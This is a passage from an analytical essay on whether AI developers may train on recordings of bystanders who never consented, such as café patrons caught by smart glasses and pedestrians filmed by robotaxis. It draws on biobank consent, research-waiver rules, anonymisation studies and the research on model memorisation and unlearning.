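The woman at the next table hasn't read the terms, so the developer would need somebody else's agreement to count as hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as always taking the same form, in which one person agrees to let another do something to them, under some description of what that is. The man can agree to what Meta does with pictures of him, but he can't give up the woman's claims, any more than he could consent to an operation on her.

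Under the Common Rule, a "legally authorized representative" can consent to research on behalf of someone who can't decide for themselves. But this authority comes from the law and concerns a particular person, so wearing recording glasses doesn't confer it. Marriage doesn't give the wearer authority to consent for a wife who can decide for herself, either. Terms that make him promise to get other people's permission may help the company blame him later, but his promise doesn't count as their consent.

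A participant could pass on a request for consent to the people she lives with. A robotics company that pays her to film housework, for example, could give her a form for her flatmate. The form could describe the area of research, who will see the recordings, how long the company will keep them and how to withdraw. If the flatmate signs, the consent is his own. This is one of the few cases where broad consent could properly cover a bystander. The company would still need to take care, because he may find it awkward to refuse when her pay depends on his answer. It would also need to ask visitors for consent or keep them out of the recording.

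### Relatives who never gave a sample

A biobank donor shares about half her DNA with each parent, child and full sibling, so her decision to donate in a sense exposes them too. Biobanks don't generally ask all these relatives for permission. A developer might therefore argue that medicine already accepts exposing bystanders on the strength of someone else's consent.

The comparison helps the developer less than it seems. A donor can't remove what she shares with her brother from her genome, so letting him veto her participation would give him control over information about her own body. The man in the café could blur or crop the woman out of his picture without losing anything. His picture also shows her directly, while a donor's genome usually reveals only a probability about her brother.

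More importantly, nobody supposes that the brother has consented. If it is acceptable to study the donor's genome without asking the brother, that is because the researchers have a worthwhile purpose, keep the data confidential and don't try to find out about him. Once someone does try, that justification no longer applies. In 2018, Californian police identified the Golden State Killer through distant relatives whose DNA profiles were on genealogy websites. Few people regret the arrest, but the relatives had wanted to research their family history, and their consent to that could hardly count as the killer's consent to a police search.

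The same distinction applies to street footage. One wheelchair user's consent may be enough for a company to train its cars to avoid all wheelchair users, but not for it to map where the others live.

### A sign on the door

Developers could instead put up a notice that says "By entering, you agree to be recorded for AI training." Film crews post similar signs when they close off part of a street. Those signs work fairly well because the crew is easy to see, the filming lasts a day or so, and anyone who objects can walk round the block.

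Under the GDPR, broad consent probably wouldn't cover people who signed nothing. According to the regulation's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Alston & Bird, "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" shouldn't count as consent. Walking into a café with a sign about recording is an action, but it doesn't show that a customer agrees to be recorded, because people come in for lunch whether or not they have read the sign.

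The Norwegian medical ethicist Berge Solberg and Hilde Eikemo, who runs the secretariat of a regional ethics committee, make a more serious case for consent without a signature. In *Passive consent for passive participation?*, they support wider use of passive consent in certain types of health research. With passive consent, researchers tell people about a study and include those who don't opt out. The case is most convincing when the notice reaches each person, refusing is easy and taking part demands nothing of them. AI training also demands nothing of bystanders, but if the notice is a sign in a café, they can refuse only by leaving.

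A gym could do better by mounting its own cameras in one room, explaining at the entrance that the recordings will be used to train AI, and offering an equally good room without cameras. Members who used the room with cameras would at least have chosen to. Signs can't offer that choice for smart glasses, because a café owner doesn't know which customers are wearing them or what Meta will do with the pictures. A notice on a robotaxi is even less use as a request for consent, because the car has already recorded a pedestrian by the time she is close enough to read it.

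Signs are still worth having, as long as nobody treats them as consent. A notice on the car with the company's name and web address would let pedestrians find out what happens to the footage and ask the company to delete it.

### The Havasupai and consent by a community

In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon. The tribe had a very high rate of diabetes and hoped to learn why. The consent form was broader and mentioned the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research implied that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, but the tribe's own tradition places their origin in the canyon. Members sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000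 to 41 of them and return the samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid.

The donors had signed a form, so their position was better than a bystander's, but its broad wording didn't match what they believed they had agreed to. A wearer who thinks "improving our products" means better translations could have the same complaint if Meta used his pictures for something very different.

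The later studies also affected members of the tribe who had never given blood. Claims about inbreeding or origins concern everyone in the group, and no one donor could have consented to them for the rest. The Declaration of Taipei therefore requires biobanks to consult the affected communities and protect their interests. The Common Rule does not override tribal laws that require researchers to disclose more before consent takes effect.

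A tribe can approve research as a group because it has members, a government and a recognised right to make decisions for the group. Researchers normally need this approval in addition to each donor's consent. If a tribal council could volunteer a member's blood against her will, the rule would protect the group by taking away her right to refuse.

Nobody could give such approval for the people in a café. A city council could approve the use of robotaxi footage for pedestrian detection and forbid other uses, but that wouldn't amount to consent from each pedestrian. The majority might also approve searching the footage for unlicensed food vendors, so a developer should consult the groups that a use is most likely to hurt, even where the city has approved it. The EDPB recommends something similar for broad consent, where groups that represent the people in the data can help explain what those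 people expect. A vendors' association could tell a robotaxi company that its members fear the archive of footage, but it couldn't waive an individual vendor's objection.

### What a developer can keep from the biobank model

Biobanks add other protections to broad consent, partly to make up for how little the donor knows. Most of these don't depend on the donor's signature. The EDPB suggests an independent body to review new projects, an independent trustee to control access to the data, and public information about each project. The Declaration of Taipei also requires plans for destroying data and for the biobank closing or changing owner. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, customers could ask it to delete their data before a sale, but their relatives had no such control over what the data revealed about them. Bystanders would be in the same position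 as those relatives if a robotaxi company went bankrupt and sold its recordings.

A public register is the easiest thing to copy. A robotaxi company could publish an entry for each model it trains on street footage, giving the purpose, the districts and months of recording, who labels the images and when it will delete them. Most pedestrians would never look at it, and those who did couldn't tell whether they were in the footage. But journalists, city councils and vendors' associations could see that the company had started looking for food trucks in its footage, which they would probably discover now only through a leak.

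Independent review would do more, because it could stop the food-truck project before it began. The reviewing body should include someone who represents bystanders, just as the EDPB's version may include a representative of the participants. It must also be able to refuse a project. A panel that the company appoints and can overrule would be a poor substitute for a hospital's ethics committee.

Limits of this kind cost money even when everyone has signed. In its 2017 recommendations to HHS, the US health department, SACHRP noted that an institution using broad consent has to record who agreed to what and check later projects against those records. The University of Oregon has no plans to offer broad consent, partly because it requires a sophisticated tracking system, according to the university's *Broad Consent* page. A developer with no bystander consents wouldn't have to track them, but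 it would still have to record where each picture came from and which uses its reviewers had allowed, or it couldn't enforce their decisions.

The robotaxi company could register its purpose fairly easily, because a reviewer can apply a purpose like "detecting pedestrians". If Meta registered "general assistant", the reviewer would have almost nothing to check. Meta could instead register each capability it wants to train with pictures from the glasses, such as reading menus or finding empty seats, and ask for a new review before adding another. Reviewers could then let Meta use pictures of menus to teach the assistant to read menus, but refuse to let it use the same pictures to teach the assistant to describe the people behind them.

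## Can developers train without identifiable recordings of strangers?

A developer can keep recognisable strangers out of its training data by paying people who agree to be recorded, or by removing the strangers from recordings it already has. Meta's case for keeping the woman in the café picture is weaker if the company could easily do either.

### Paying people to appear

Sony's AI research division built a set of photographs called FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, to test whether computer vision models work equally well for different groups. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Participants sent in pictures of themselves, and any friend or relative who also appeared in a picture had to sign a consent form too.

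Sony removed strangers from the background of its pictures because they hadn't given written consent. Annotators marked where each stranger was, an image generator filled the space with invented background, and staff checked every picture by hand. About a tenth of the pictures contained a person or an item, such as a number plate or credit card, that had to be removed. Models that find people, faces and poses did about as well on the edited pictures as on the originals. So removing a stranger doesn't spoil the rest of a picture, although a model can't learn about strangers from pictures that no longer contain any.

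Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more for checking, legal services and a data platform. Since it kept 10,318 pictures, each usable one cost about $74, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. A second project could reuse much of this preparation, but at the purchase price alone, about $30 per usable picture, a million pictures would still cost $30 million. Meta could pay that, but a small robotics company probably couldn't. Pictures without people are much cheaper. Xiang and colleagues mention a set that cost $1.08 per picture, so a developer that only needs menus could buy pictures of menus.

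Sony rejected a fifth of the pictures because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because of signs that people had submitted photos of somebody else to collect the fee. Staff then searched for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 online, so they removed those 14 as well. Paying for pictures can therefore create new bystanders, because people may sell photos of strangers.

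FHIBE's participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Withdrawal works better here than it would for most datasets because nobody may train models on the pictures except to detect or reduce bias (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Sony can therefore delete a picture without many models having already learned from it. But the same restriction means FHIBE doesn't show that anyone can train a large model entirely on data from people who agreed.

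Requiring consent can also limit who and what the pictures show. Participants had to pass an English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, presumably because of their privacy laws. On a measure of visual diversity, FHIBE scored 70, higher than two earlier sets collected with consent (29 and 42) but lower than three collected without it (86 to 151). People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture. A robotaxi trained only on such pictures might not recognise somebody half hidden behind a van.

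### First-person video with consent

For the glasses case, the closest equivalent is video that volunteers record with head-mounted cameras. The best-known collection is Ego4D, which has 3,670 hours from 931 wearers in nine countries, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). The wearers gave informed consent and could review and cut their own video. According to *Ego4D* (2021), recording generally took place either in a controlled setting where all participants had consented, or in public, where the researchers blurred strangers' faces and other identifying details instead of getting their consent.

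*HumanCOIN* (2026) has 12,500 hours of video, more than three times as much as Ego4D, with written consent from every participant and blurred faces in every released view. It shows people handling objects, which is the kind of video a housework robot needs to learn from. This is strong evidence that robotics companies can collect video with consent on a useful scale.

Bystanders can appear even in recordings that aren't meant to include them. For *Ego-OSCAR* (2026), contributors recorded their own routines in places where the owner had given permission, and didn't set out to film people in public. Household members and visitors appeared anyway, so the researchers ran software over every session to blur faces and screens.

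*SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) has unusually detailed rules for handling people who aren't taking part. The researchers scheduled public activities for quiet times where possible. They cut any indoor segment that showed the face of someone who hadn't consented, and any conversation with someone outside the study. Outdoors, they blurred faces automatically and checked the results by hand. These rules would have kept the woman in the café out of the released data. But footage of a café at a quiet time won't teach an assistant much about finding a seat at lunchtime. A developer that needs footage of a crowded café could rent one for a day and pay thirty consenting people to eat lunch there.

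These rules mostly cover what researchers release. The researchers have still recorded the strangers, and whoever checks the blurring sees the faces the software missed. It is better for two or three trained people to do this check before labelling than for hundreds of contractors to see the originals.

### How many faces does blurring miss?

Blurring software runs a detector for faces and number plates, then smears the pixels in each region the detector finds. Other software replaces the real face with an invented one. Both fail if the detector misses the face.

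*Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) compared several tools on street recordings with 349 hand-marked faces, counting a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of it. EgoBlur, built for recordings from research glasses, protected only 43% at its default setting. A more sensitive setting raised this to 60%, but also raised the number of regions blurred by mistake from 3 to 148. Buettner and colleagues' own tool protected 97%. They had tuned it on these recordings, but it did equally well on PP4AV, a public set of driving images they had set aside for testing.

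A protection rate of 97% or 98% sounds high, but street cameras record a lot of faces. PP4AV has 3,203 frames with 3,597 marked faces, and the tool left 80 of them unprotected. For a robotaxi company that keeps a million similar frames, the calculation is:

- miss rate: 80 ÷ 3,597 = 2.2%
- faces per frame: 3,597 ÷ 3,203 = 1.12
- unprotected faces per frame: 0.022 × 1.12 = 0.025
- unprotected faces in a million frames: about 25,000.

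A single camera that saves ten frames a second produces a million frames in 28 hours. Fewer than 25,000 people would be exposed, since each appears in many frames. If the tool missed faces at random, a pedestrian in view for five seconds, or 50 frames, would have a 67% chance of being exposed at least once (1 − 0.978⁵⁰). In practice, consecutive frames look alike and the tool tends to miss the same face repeatedly, so fewer people are exposed, but for longer.

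Most of these faces would be hard to recognise. Of the 80, the tool skipped 58 because it estimated that they were under 8 pixels across. Another 12 were turned away from the camera, and 3 were marking errors. The tool missed 3 of the remaining 7 faces and only partly covered the other 4. At this rate, a million frames would expose about 2,200 clearer faces, although an estimate based on 7 cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Buettner and colleagues also warn that an acquaintance or a machine might still recognise a face below their size limit.

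The tool takes about three seconds per frame on one powerful graphics card, so the million frames would take about 35 days. A company can shorten that by using many cards at once, and running the tool is still far cheaper than paying $10.75 per picture.

### What altered faces do to the model

Altering faces in training images seems to do almost no harm to a model that only has to detect pedestrians. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) trained two detectors on original street images, on blurred ones and on ones with synthetic faces, then tested them all on unaltered images. The detectors trained on altered images showed no statistically significant loss in performance. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) likewise found that altering faces had little or no effect on models that outline objects in two driving datasets.

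The results are worse for models that locate points on the body, such as the eyes, shoulders and knees. Blurring faces severely degraded these models on COCO, a general collection of photographs in which faces are more prominent. Replacing faces with realistic synthetic ones did considerably less damage.

Buettner and colleagues found the same pattern on streets with a different test. They ran an existing pose model on altered images and measured how closely its output matched its output on the originals. On their own recordings, the score was 54 out of 100 after blurring and 80 with synthetic heads. For points on the head alone, it was 22 and 70. The direction the synthetic heads faced was typically off by only about three degrees. But synthetic heads made people slightly easier to recognise than blurring did. Face recognition software matched 6.2% of them to the original face, compared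 with 4.0% after blurring.

Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy*, argue that existing methods either protect pedestrians too little or make the data less useful. The detection results are a partial exception, because blurred data remains useful for detection. But *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) gives their view some support. Among the methods it compared, those that left human detection almost unchanged were among the worst at hiding personal attributes from a classifier.

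### Altering voices

The simplest way to disguise a voice is to raise or lower its pitch, as Meta does for its reviewers. This is weak protection, because anyone who guesses the size of the shift can undo it, and the speaker keeps her accent and rhythm. Voice conversion software goes further by separating what was said from the speaker's characteristics, then generating the same words in another voice.

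Neither method changes the words, so a woman who gives her name and address over the phone is still identifiable. SuperMemory-VQA released transcripts instead of sound and removed private information by hand. *EgoLife* (2025), another first-person dataset, muted sensitive passages. Smart glasses could keep only one person's speech, but a meeting recorder can't, so its developer might need to train on converted voices. These would probably teach the model less about how people really speak.

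### Filtering before anything leaves the wearer

If software removes strangers from a recording before it reaches the company, labellers can't see them and a leak of the company's archive can't expose them. *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built to do this with models that run locally. The system divides each frame into regions, describes each region, and compares the description with the wearer's earlier decisions. It then keeps the region, masks it, or asks the wearer what to do.

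In a test with ten wearers, EgoVeil masked 84% of the regions they wanted hidden. In one comparison, its overall accuracy rose from 57%, not much better than guessing, to 96% once it could use all of the wearer's earlier decisions.

In the café example, this design protects the man wearing the glasses, but the woman at the next table is the one who needs protection. He may train his glasses to hide his bank card and never think of her. Blurring everyone by default would protect her better and wouldn't require learning anyone's preferences, although it would still miss some people.

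### Recognising someone without her face

Software can match images of the same person without a clear view of their face, much as people recognise friends from behind. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had a surprisingly small effect on this matching.

Chen, Thaqi and colleagues tested this on 50 clips of people filmed from outside (*Generative Video Anonymization*, 2026). They took images from the first part of each original clip and had software look for the same person in the last part of the altered clips. The table shows how often the software's first choice was right, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

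| What happened to the person | Matched by face | Matched by body and clothes | Matched by gait | Body pose preserved (1 = fully) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 95% | 83% | – |
| Face replaced | 22% | 98% | 77% | 0.91 |
| Whole body blurred | 68% | 79% | 62% | 0.63 |
| Whole body replaced with a synthetic person | 5% | 25% | 43% | 0.54 |
| Whole body covered in grey | 4% | 6% | 21% | 0.29 |

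Replacing the face did nothing to stop the software from matching the body. Replacing the whole person helped a lot, but lost much of the pose. Gait was the hardest to hide because it is part of the movement that the method is meant to preserve.

These figures probably overstate the risk that software would recognise a pedestrian on another day, because both parts of each clip show her in the same clothes and usually in the same surroundings. When Chen and colleagues used first-person video from a museum, the software matched only 29% of people, even in unaltered footage. Matching two images doesn't produce a name, but it lets someone who has one labelled image of a person find others, and a company with an archive of street footage could follow her from one junction to the next on the same afternoon.

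The place where people are recorded can also identify them. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* shows that current AI models can work out a location from a single photo. Robotaxi companies don't need to do this, since they already record where each car is. Franchi and colleagues cite a study of 1.5 million people's movements in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them. They also describe a Canadian case about a woman photographed by Google Street View outside her home. Google had blurred her face, but the court found that others could still identify her from details such as her number plate and address.

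First-person video also contains clues about the person wearing the camera, who is almost never in the picture. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to match first-person videos to other recordings of the same wearer. The best model's first choice was right 81% of the time when it searched other first-person videos, and 50% when it searched third-person videos. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. The models could infer the room from the footage, which may have made matching easier.

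Li and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models recovered the wearer's gender with up to 73% accuracy, race with 65% and age group with 80%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 61%, 54% and 79%, so the models barely improved on that for age. The identity results matter more for bystanders, because someone who can work out whose glasses recorded a bedroom can probably guess who the woman with the blurred face is.

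### Groups in blurred street footage

The company that supplied the New York images to Franchi and colleagues blurs whole pedestrians, which already makes crowded scenes less useful. The researchers could still map food trucks, which weren't blurred, so even perfect protection for individuals wouldn't have hidden the food vendors. The researchers also searched for nurses, police officers, protesters and people in religious dress.

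At a strict setting, nine out of ten objects the detector labeled as food trucks in the test images were food trucks, but it found only half of the trucks. Those misses protect vendors less than they seem to, because with so many cars on the road, a vendor missed at noon may appear in another car's footage ten minutes later. The researchers mapped delivery workers using only lunchtime images, and someone could make a new map every day.

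A developer could blur carts, uniforms and delivery boxes as well, but it would have to think of every group in advance. It would also remove things a car should recognise, since a cyclist with a large box on his back moves differently from one without. Deleting footage early and restricting who can search it would protect groups better than more blurring.

### When a model reproduces its training data

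A model may memorise some of its training recordings, so that it can reproduce them exactly or almost exactly even after the developer deletes them. Most of the research on memorisation concerns diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written prompt.

In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) show mathematically, under some simplifying assumptions, that if a model has learned one pair of prompt and picture accurately enough, the prompt can point it towards that picture from the first step of generating an image. A common technique for making the output follow the prompt more closely then exaggerates whatever distinguishes that picture from the average.

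A model can copy all or part of a training picture. *TACO* (2026) explains that models memorise repeated examples more easily because these carry more weight in training, and that a specific caption strengthens the link between the words and the picture. By this reasoning, a caption like "woman eating soup with a parrot on her shoulder" is riskier than "woman eating alone". *GenEAva* (2025) describes a related problem, identity memorisation, in which the generated picture is new but the face belongs to a real person in the training data.

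*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) tracks how memorisation develops during training. As models trained on one target, their output went from the general idea of it to an exact copy, both for pictures and for short video clips. In one experiment on editing pictures of people, a memorised person's identity replaced that of the person in the picture. The researchers deliberately trained each memory on a single target, so their results don't show how often models memorise someone in the background.

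In principle, speech models can memorise their training data too. A model that generates speech might reproduce a voice from that data, and one that transcribes speech might insert a name that appeared in it many times. Repetition would presumably make memorisation more likely here as well.

So the woman in the café, who appears once and without her name, is at low risk. The wife is at higher risk if her husband wears the glasses every day, because she may be in hundreds of pictures. Removing duplicate files, a standard precaution, wouldn't help her, since the pictures are all different. The developer could instead limit how many pictures it uses from each pair of glasses, which doesn't require recognising anyone.

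Models that don't generate anything can still reveal something about their training data. *CityGuard* (2026) reports an attack meant to identify which images were used to train a model that matches people across street cameras. Of the images the attack flagged, 81.5% had been in the training set, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That model is trained to tell individuals apart, so a pedestrian detector probably reveals less. The attacker must also already have a suitable image of the person, and learns only that the developer trained on it.

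### What unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model. To reduce the computation that retraining requires, a developer can split the data into, say, twenty parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Deleting a picture then requires retraining only one of the twenty models. This may be practical for a small pedestrian detector, but it is much less attractive for a large assistant, which benefits from learning from all its data together.

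Instead of retraining, developers can adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the example. This is hard to verify, because even if a thousand prompts fail to produce the picture, another one might.

No form of unlearning deletes the file from the archive, removes the description a labeller wrote, or recalls copies of the model that other people have downloaded. Unlearning also leaves general abilities in place. If a vendor had her pictures unlearned from a food-truck detector, the detector would still find her truck, because it learned what food trucks look like from pictures of other trucks. The developer also has to find her pictures first, which may mean identifying her.

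Unlearning would do very little for the woman in the café, because her one picture barely changes the model. Deleting the file helps her far more. Unlearning is worth the effort for someone a model has memorised, who is more likely to be the wife.

Differential privacy reduces the problem during training. The developer caps how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise, so that the result would be nearly the same without that example. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It also protects people who appear once much better than people who appear often, unless the developer applies the cap to all of a person's pictures together. To protect the wife, the developer could apply the cap to everything from her husband's glasses.

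### Does the robotaxi need to know who is crossing?

The detection results suggest that a developer can blur every face before training a pedestrian detector with almost no loss of detection accuracy. The car's cameras must still capture pedestrians' unblurred faces as it drives past, but the car doesn't have to save those images.

Predicting what she will do next is harder. A person looking at her phone may step into the road, while one who has turned towards the car has probably seen it. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) reviews earlier work in which adding head and body direction improved predictions one or two seconds ahead, but not three or four. Its own virtual reality experiment with automated shuttles found that eye gaze improves predictions beyond what head direction provides, especially when the pedestrian's and shuttle's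 paths meet at a sharp angle.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 to 28 metres in one or two seconds, so the pedestrians whose gaze matters most are close enough for their faces to be recognisable. Blurring those faces would remove information that could prevent a collision. Replacing them with synthetic heads is a reasonable compromise, since it preserves head direction fairly well. Buettner and colleagues' method isn't designed to preserve where the eyes point, but developers could study that with volunteers, as in the virtual reality experiment.

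A robotaxi developer can't remove everything that identifies a pedestrian, because posture and movement are part of what the car has to learn. It can keep single frames for training detectors, since a single frame doesn't show how somebody walks, and use clips of a few seconds only to train prediction. The developer therefore needs recordings of real strangers, but it doesn't need their faces or a searchable archive of where they went.

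### Does the assistant need the woman in the café?

To train a model to translate menus, Meta could crop the picture to the menu or paint the woman out, as Sony did with strangers in its photographs. It could also discard any picture in which people take up much of the frame, because it has plenty of others.

Training an assistant to find an empty seat requires pictures of people sitting in the other seats, but those people can be synthetic. Replacing a real person's whole body with a synthetic one loses much of the original pose, which matters less when the assistant only has to learn whether a seat is taken. Telling a blind wearer whether the waiter is looking at him requires training on faces that show where people are looking, and the developer can pay people to provide these. An assistant can recognise the wearer's friends from photos that those friends have agreed to supply.

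Meta would lose variety. Real customers use the glasses in bad light, in crowded rooms and for purposes that nobody at the company would think to stage. Removing strangers from the pictures would preserve much of this variety, but not how the strangers look and behave. Paid recordings could fill part of that gap, and Meta could afford them, though a small company might not. These options weaken any argument that Meta should be excused from asking for consent because it has no practical alternative.

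## When may consent be waived, and would AI training qualify?

A developer that can't get bystanders' consent could instead seek permission to proceed without it. In research, an ethics committee can grant a waiver of consent, which allows a study that meets set conditions to go ahead without asking its subjects. A waiver doesn't imply that the bystander agreed to anything, unlike the terms of service that a wearer accepts.

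Committees often waive consent for studies of existing medical records. According to recommendations that the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) hosts online, they generally do so if the information isn't particularly sensitive, the researchers can keep it confidential, and the study wouldn't be practicable without a waiver. Some university hospitals tell all incoming patients that researchers may look at their records, and others let patients refuse.

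Committees also waive consent for some trials. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian trial of 15,413 patients at 84 centres that compared two ways of setting the temperature of kidney dialysis fluid. Both methods carried little risk, each centre used one of them for its patients, and asking patients individually for consent would have severely biased the results.

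The Common Rule seldom applies to a company that trains its own models, and a committee might not count the woman in the café as a research subject. But the rule's conditions for waiving consent are a good test of whether a developer has an acceptable reason for not asking, so we will assume here that the rule applies and that she is a subject.

### The conditions

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, at 45 CFR 46.116(f), a committee may waive consent only if it finds and documents that:

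- the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects
- the researchers couldn't practicably carry it out without the waiver
- if the research uses identifiable information, the researchers couldn't practicably do it with information that identifies nobody
- the waiver won't adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare
- the subjects will get additional relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

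Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. Maloy and Bass explain that the 2018 revision of the Common Rule added the condition about identifiable information. This condition matters a good deal for AI training because developers can often blur people or crop them out.

A committee can't waive consent for someone who has refused to give broad consent. Maloy and Bass give the example of a patient who asks what kinds of research a university's tissue bank might do, objects to one of them and declines to sign. A researcher can't then ask the committee for permission to use her tissue anyway. Similarly, if a robotics company gave a broad consent form to a paid participant's flatmate and he refused to sign, the company would have to leave him out of its data.

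This rule protects only people who have been asked for consent. Meta has never asked the woman in the café, so she has never refused, and a developer could avoid the rule by asking nobody. Canada's rule is better in this respect. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the national policy on research ethics, requires researchers who reuse identifiable information without consent to comply with any known preferences people have expressed about its use. A woman wearing a "do not record" badge has expressed such a preference, and so has a pedestrian who writes to a robotaxi company.

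The Canadian policy has five other conditions for reusing identifiable information. The information must be essential to the research, its use must be unlikely to harm the people concerned, and researchers must protect their privacy and obtain any other permission they need. Asking for consent must also be impossible or impracticable. If the information identifies nobody, researchers don't need consent, but a committee must still review the project.

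The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), require that the research pose minimal risk, be impracticable without a waiver, and have important social value. The American list lacks the last condition. A committee should first consider whether a modified form of consent would let people understand roughly what the study is about and decide whether to take part. When researchers reuse stored data, the risk must be minimal both for each person and for the group that person belongs to. A search of street footage for unlicensed food trucks would fail that test even if nobody could identify individual vendors, because it could harm vendors as a group.

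Siriwardana and colleagues compared 14 sets of guidelines, including these international ones. All 14 require that the research pose minimal risk and be impracticable without a waiver. Australia also requires that there be no known or likely reason to think participants would have refused. That would be a serious obstacle in the glasses case, because the surveys suggest that most people would refuse. Australia further requires that commercial use of the data not deprive participants of financial benefits they are entitled to. This would rarely affect an AI developer, since bystanders generally aren't entitled to any.

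### What justifies a waiver

The regulations list conditions without explaining why meeting them makes it acceptable not to ask. In *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016) offer a justification. They argue that, when getting consent is impracticable, research without it is permissible if it infringes no right of the participants, or if it infringes a right only in a minor way and the expected social value outweighs the infringement.

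Gelinas and colleagues' view seems stricter than O'Neil's view that researchers don't need consent if there is no right for it to waive. Suppose a company can train a pedestrian detector on blurred footage without infringing anybody's rights. On O'Neil's view, the company could go ahead even if asking for consent were easy, whereas Gelinas and colleagues would still want it to ask. One reason to prefer the stricter view is that people can care about how others use recordings of them even when they have no right to control that use. If asking would be very easy, a company that doesn't bother is treating their wishes as unimportant.

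The disagreement makes no practical difference for pedestrians, because nobody can easily ask them for consent. It matters more for people who live with someone who is recording. A participant who films her own kitchen for a robotics company can easily ask her flatmate, so on the stricter view the company should have her do so, even if the training is harmless.

On this ground, social value can justify only minor infringements. That limits what developers can excuse, since most of them expect their products to be enormously valuable. Showing labellers a video of the wife undressing isn't minor, so no amount of social value would justify it on this ground. Training on the café picture after somebody has cropped the woman out probably infringes no right at all. The difficult cases are in between, such as an uncropped café scene that a contractor looks at for half a minute.

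### The stroke patients who couldn't be asked

Both the regulations and the moral argument depend on what "impracticable" means. A well-known example is a Canadian registry meant to help improve stroke care, which Tu and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004. Nurses asked patients for consent before enrolling them, and about 39% of eligible patients took part in the first phase and about 51% in the second.

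The larger problem was that the patients missing from the registry died more often. About 22% of those who didn't enroll died in hospital, compared with about 7% of those who did. If half of all patients had enrolled and these death rates had held, the registry would have shown 7% of stroke patients dying in hospital when the true figure was more than 14%. A hospital's death rate could therefore have appeared to be half what it was.

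*Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry* describes the registry's second phase, from June to December 2002. Experienced research nurses recruited patients and recorded why others were missing. Some had refused, some couldn't consent because of a language or other communication barrier, and some had left hospital before a nurse could approach them. A severe stroke can leave a person unable to speak, so many of the sickest patients were probably also the hardest to ask for consent. Hospitals also varied in what proportion of patients nurses approached and what proportion of those patients agreed. So before waiving consent, a committee could reasonably ask whether the hospitals with lower rates should improve their recruitment.

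The same bias would affect robotaxi footage if a company used only footage of pedestrians who had agreed. It would include plenty of people with time to stop and talk, but few who were running for a bus or walking home drunk at night, and those are the people a car most needs to recognise. The argument doesn't help the developer of a menu translator, because leaving out people who refuse to be photographed wouldn't leave out unusual menus.

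There are two good objections to using bias as a reason for a waiver. One is that researchers can often correct it. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* (2024) reports a claim by Rothstein and Shoben that people overestimate the effect of consent bias and that statistical techniques can correct it, though others dispute this. A developer could, for example, give more weight in training to the few drunk pedestrians who had agreed, or hire actors to stagger across a closed road. But giving more weight to an example doesn't add variety, and it can't help if a group is missing altogether.

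The other objection is that bias doesn't make asking impracticable. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, point out that researchers can ask everybody, get a biased sample and still finish the study. The results are less useful, so they think a committee should consider bias when judging the study's social value. If bias counted as impracticability, a developer could waive consent because too many people would refuse, a reason that O'Neil considers highly questionable. The nurses' log separates patients who said no from patients nobody could ask. A robotaxi company could likewise estimate how many people would refuse by stopping a few hundred pedestrians, explaining the training and recording their answers.

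### Cost, scale and design

Laurijssen and colleagues reviewed 42 articles and found four meanings of "impractical". Asking for consent may demand too much of researchers, make the results invalid, harm participants or be meaningless to them. All four problems arise with bystanders. For example, Meta can't ask millions of strangers one by one, contacting the woman in the café would mean identifying her, and her agreement to the training of "a general assistant" wouldn't mean much.

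None of the articles specifies how many people are too many to ask. One reported that ethics committees preferred an absolute number, while researchers preferred to compare the number with the project's resources. Both approaches have strange results for AI training. With an absolute number, a company could make a waiver easier to get by recording more people. If the number is compared with resources, a small robotics company could use strangers' recordings when Meta couldn't, although the strangers would have the same complaint.

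The Canadian policy is a sensible middle position. Under it, consent may be impracticable when a group is very large or hard to trace, and the resources needed to contact people can impose undue hardship. But the hardship has to jeopardise the research, not just inconvenience the researchers. The cost of blurring and paid recordings would hardly jeopardise a translation feature at a company of Meta's size.

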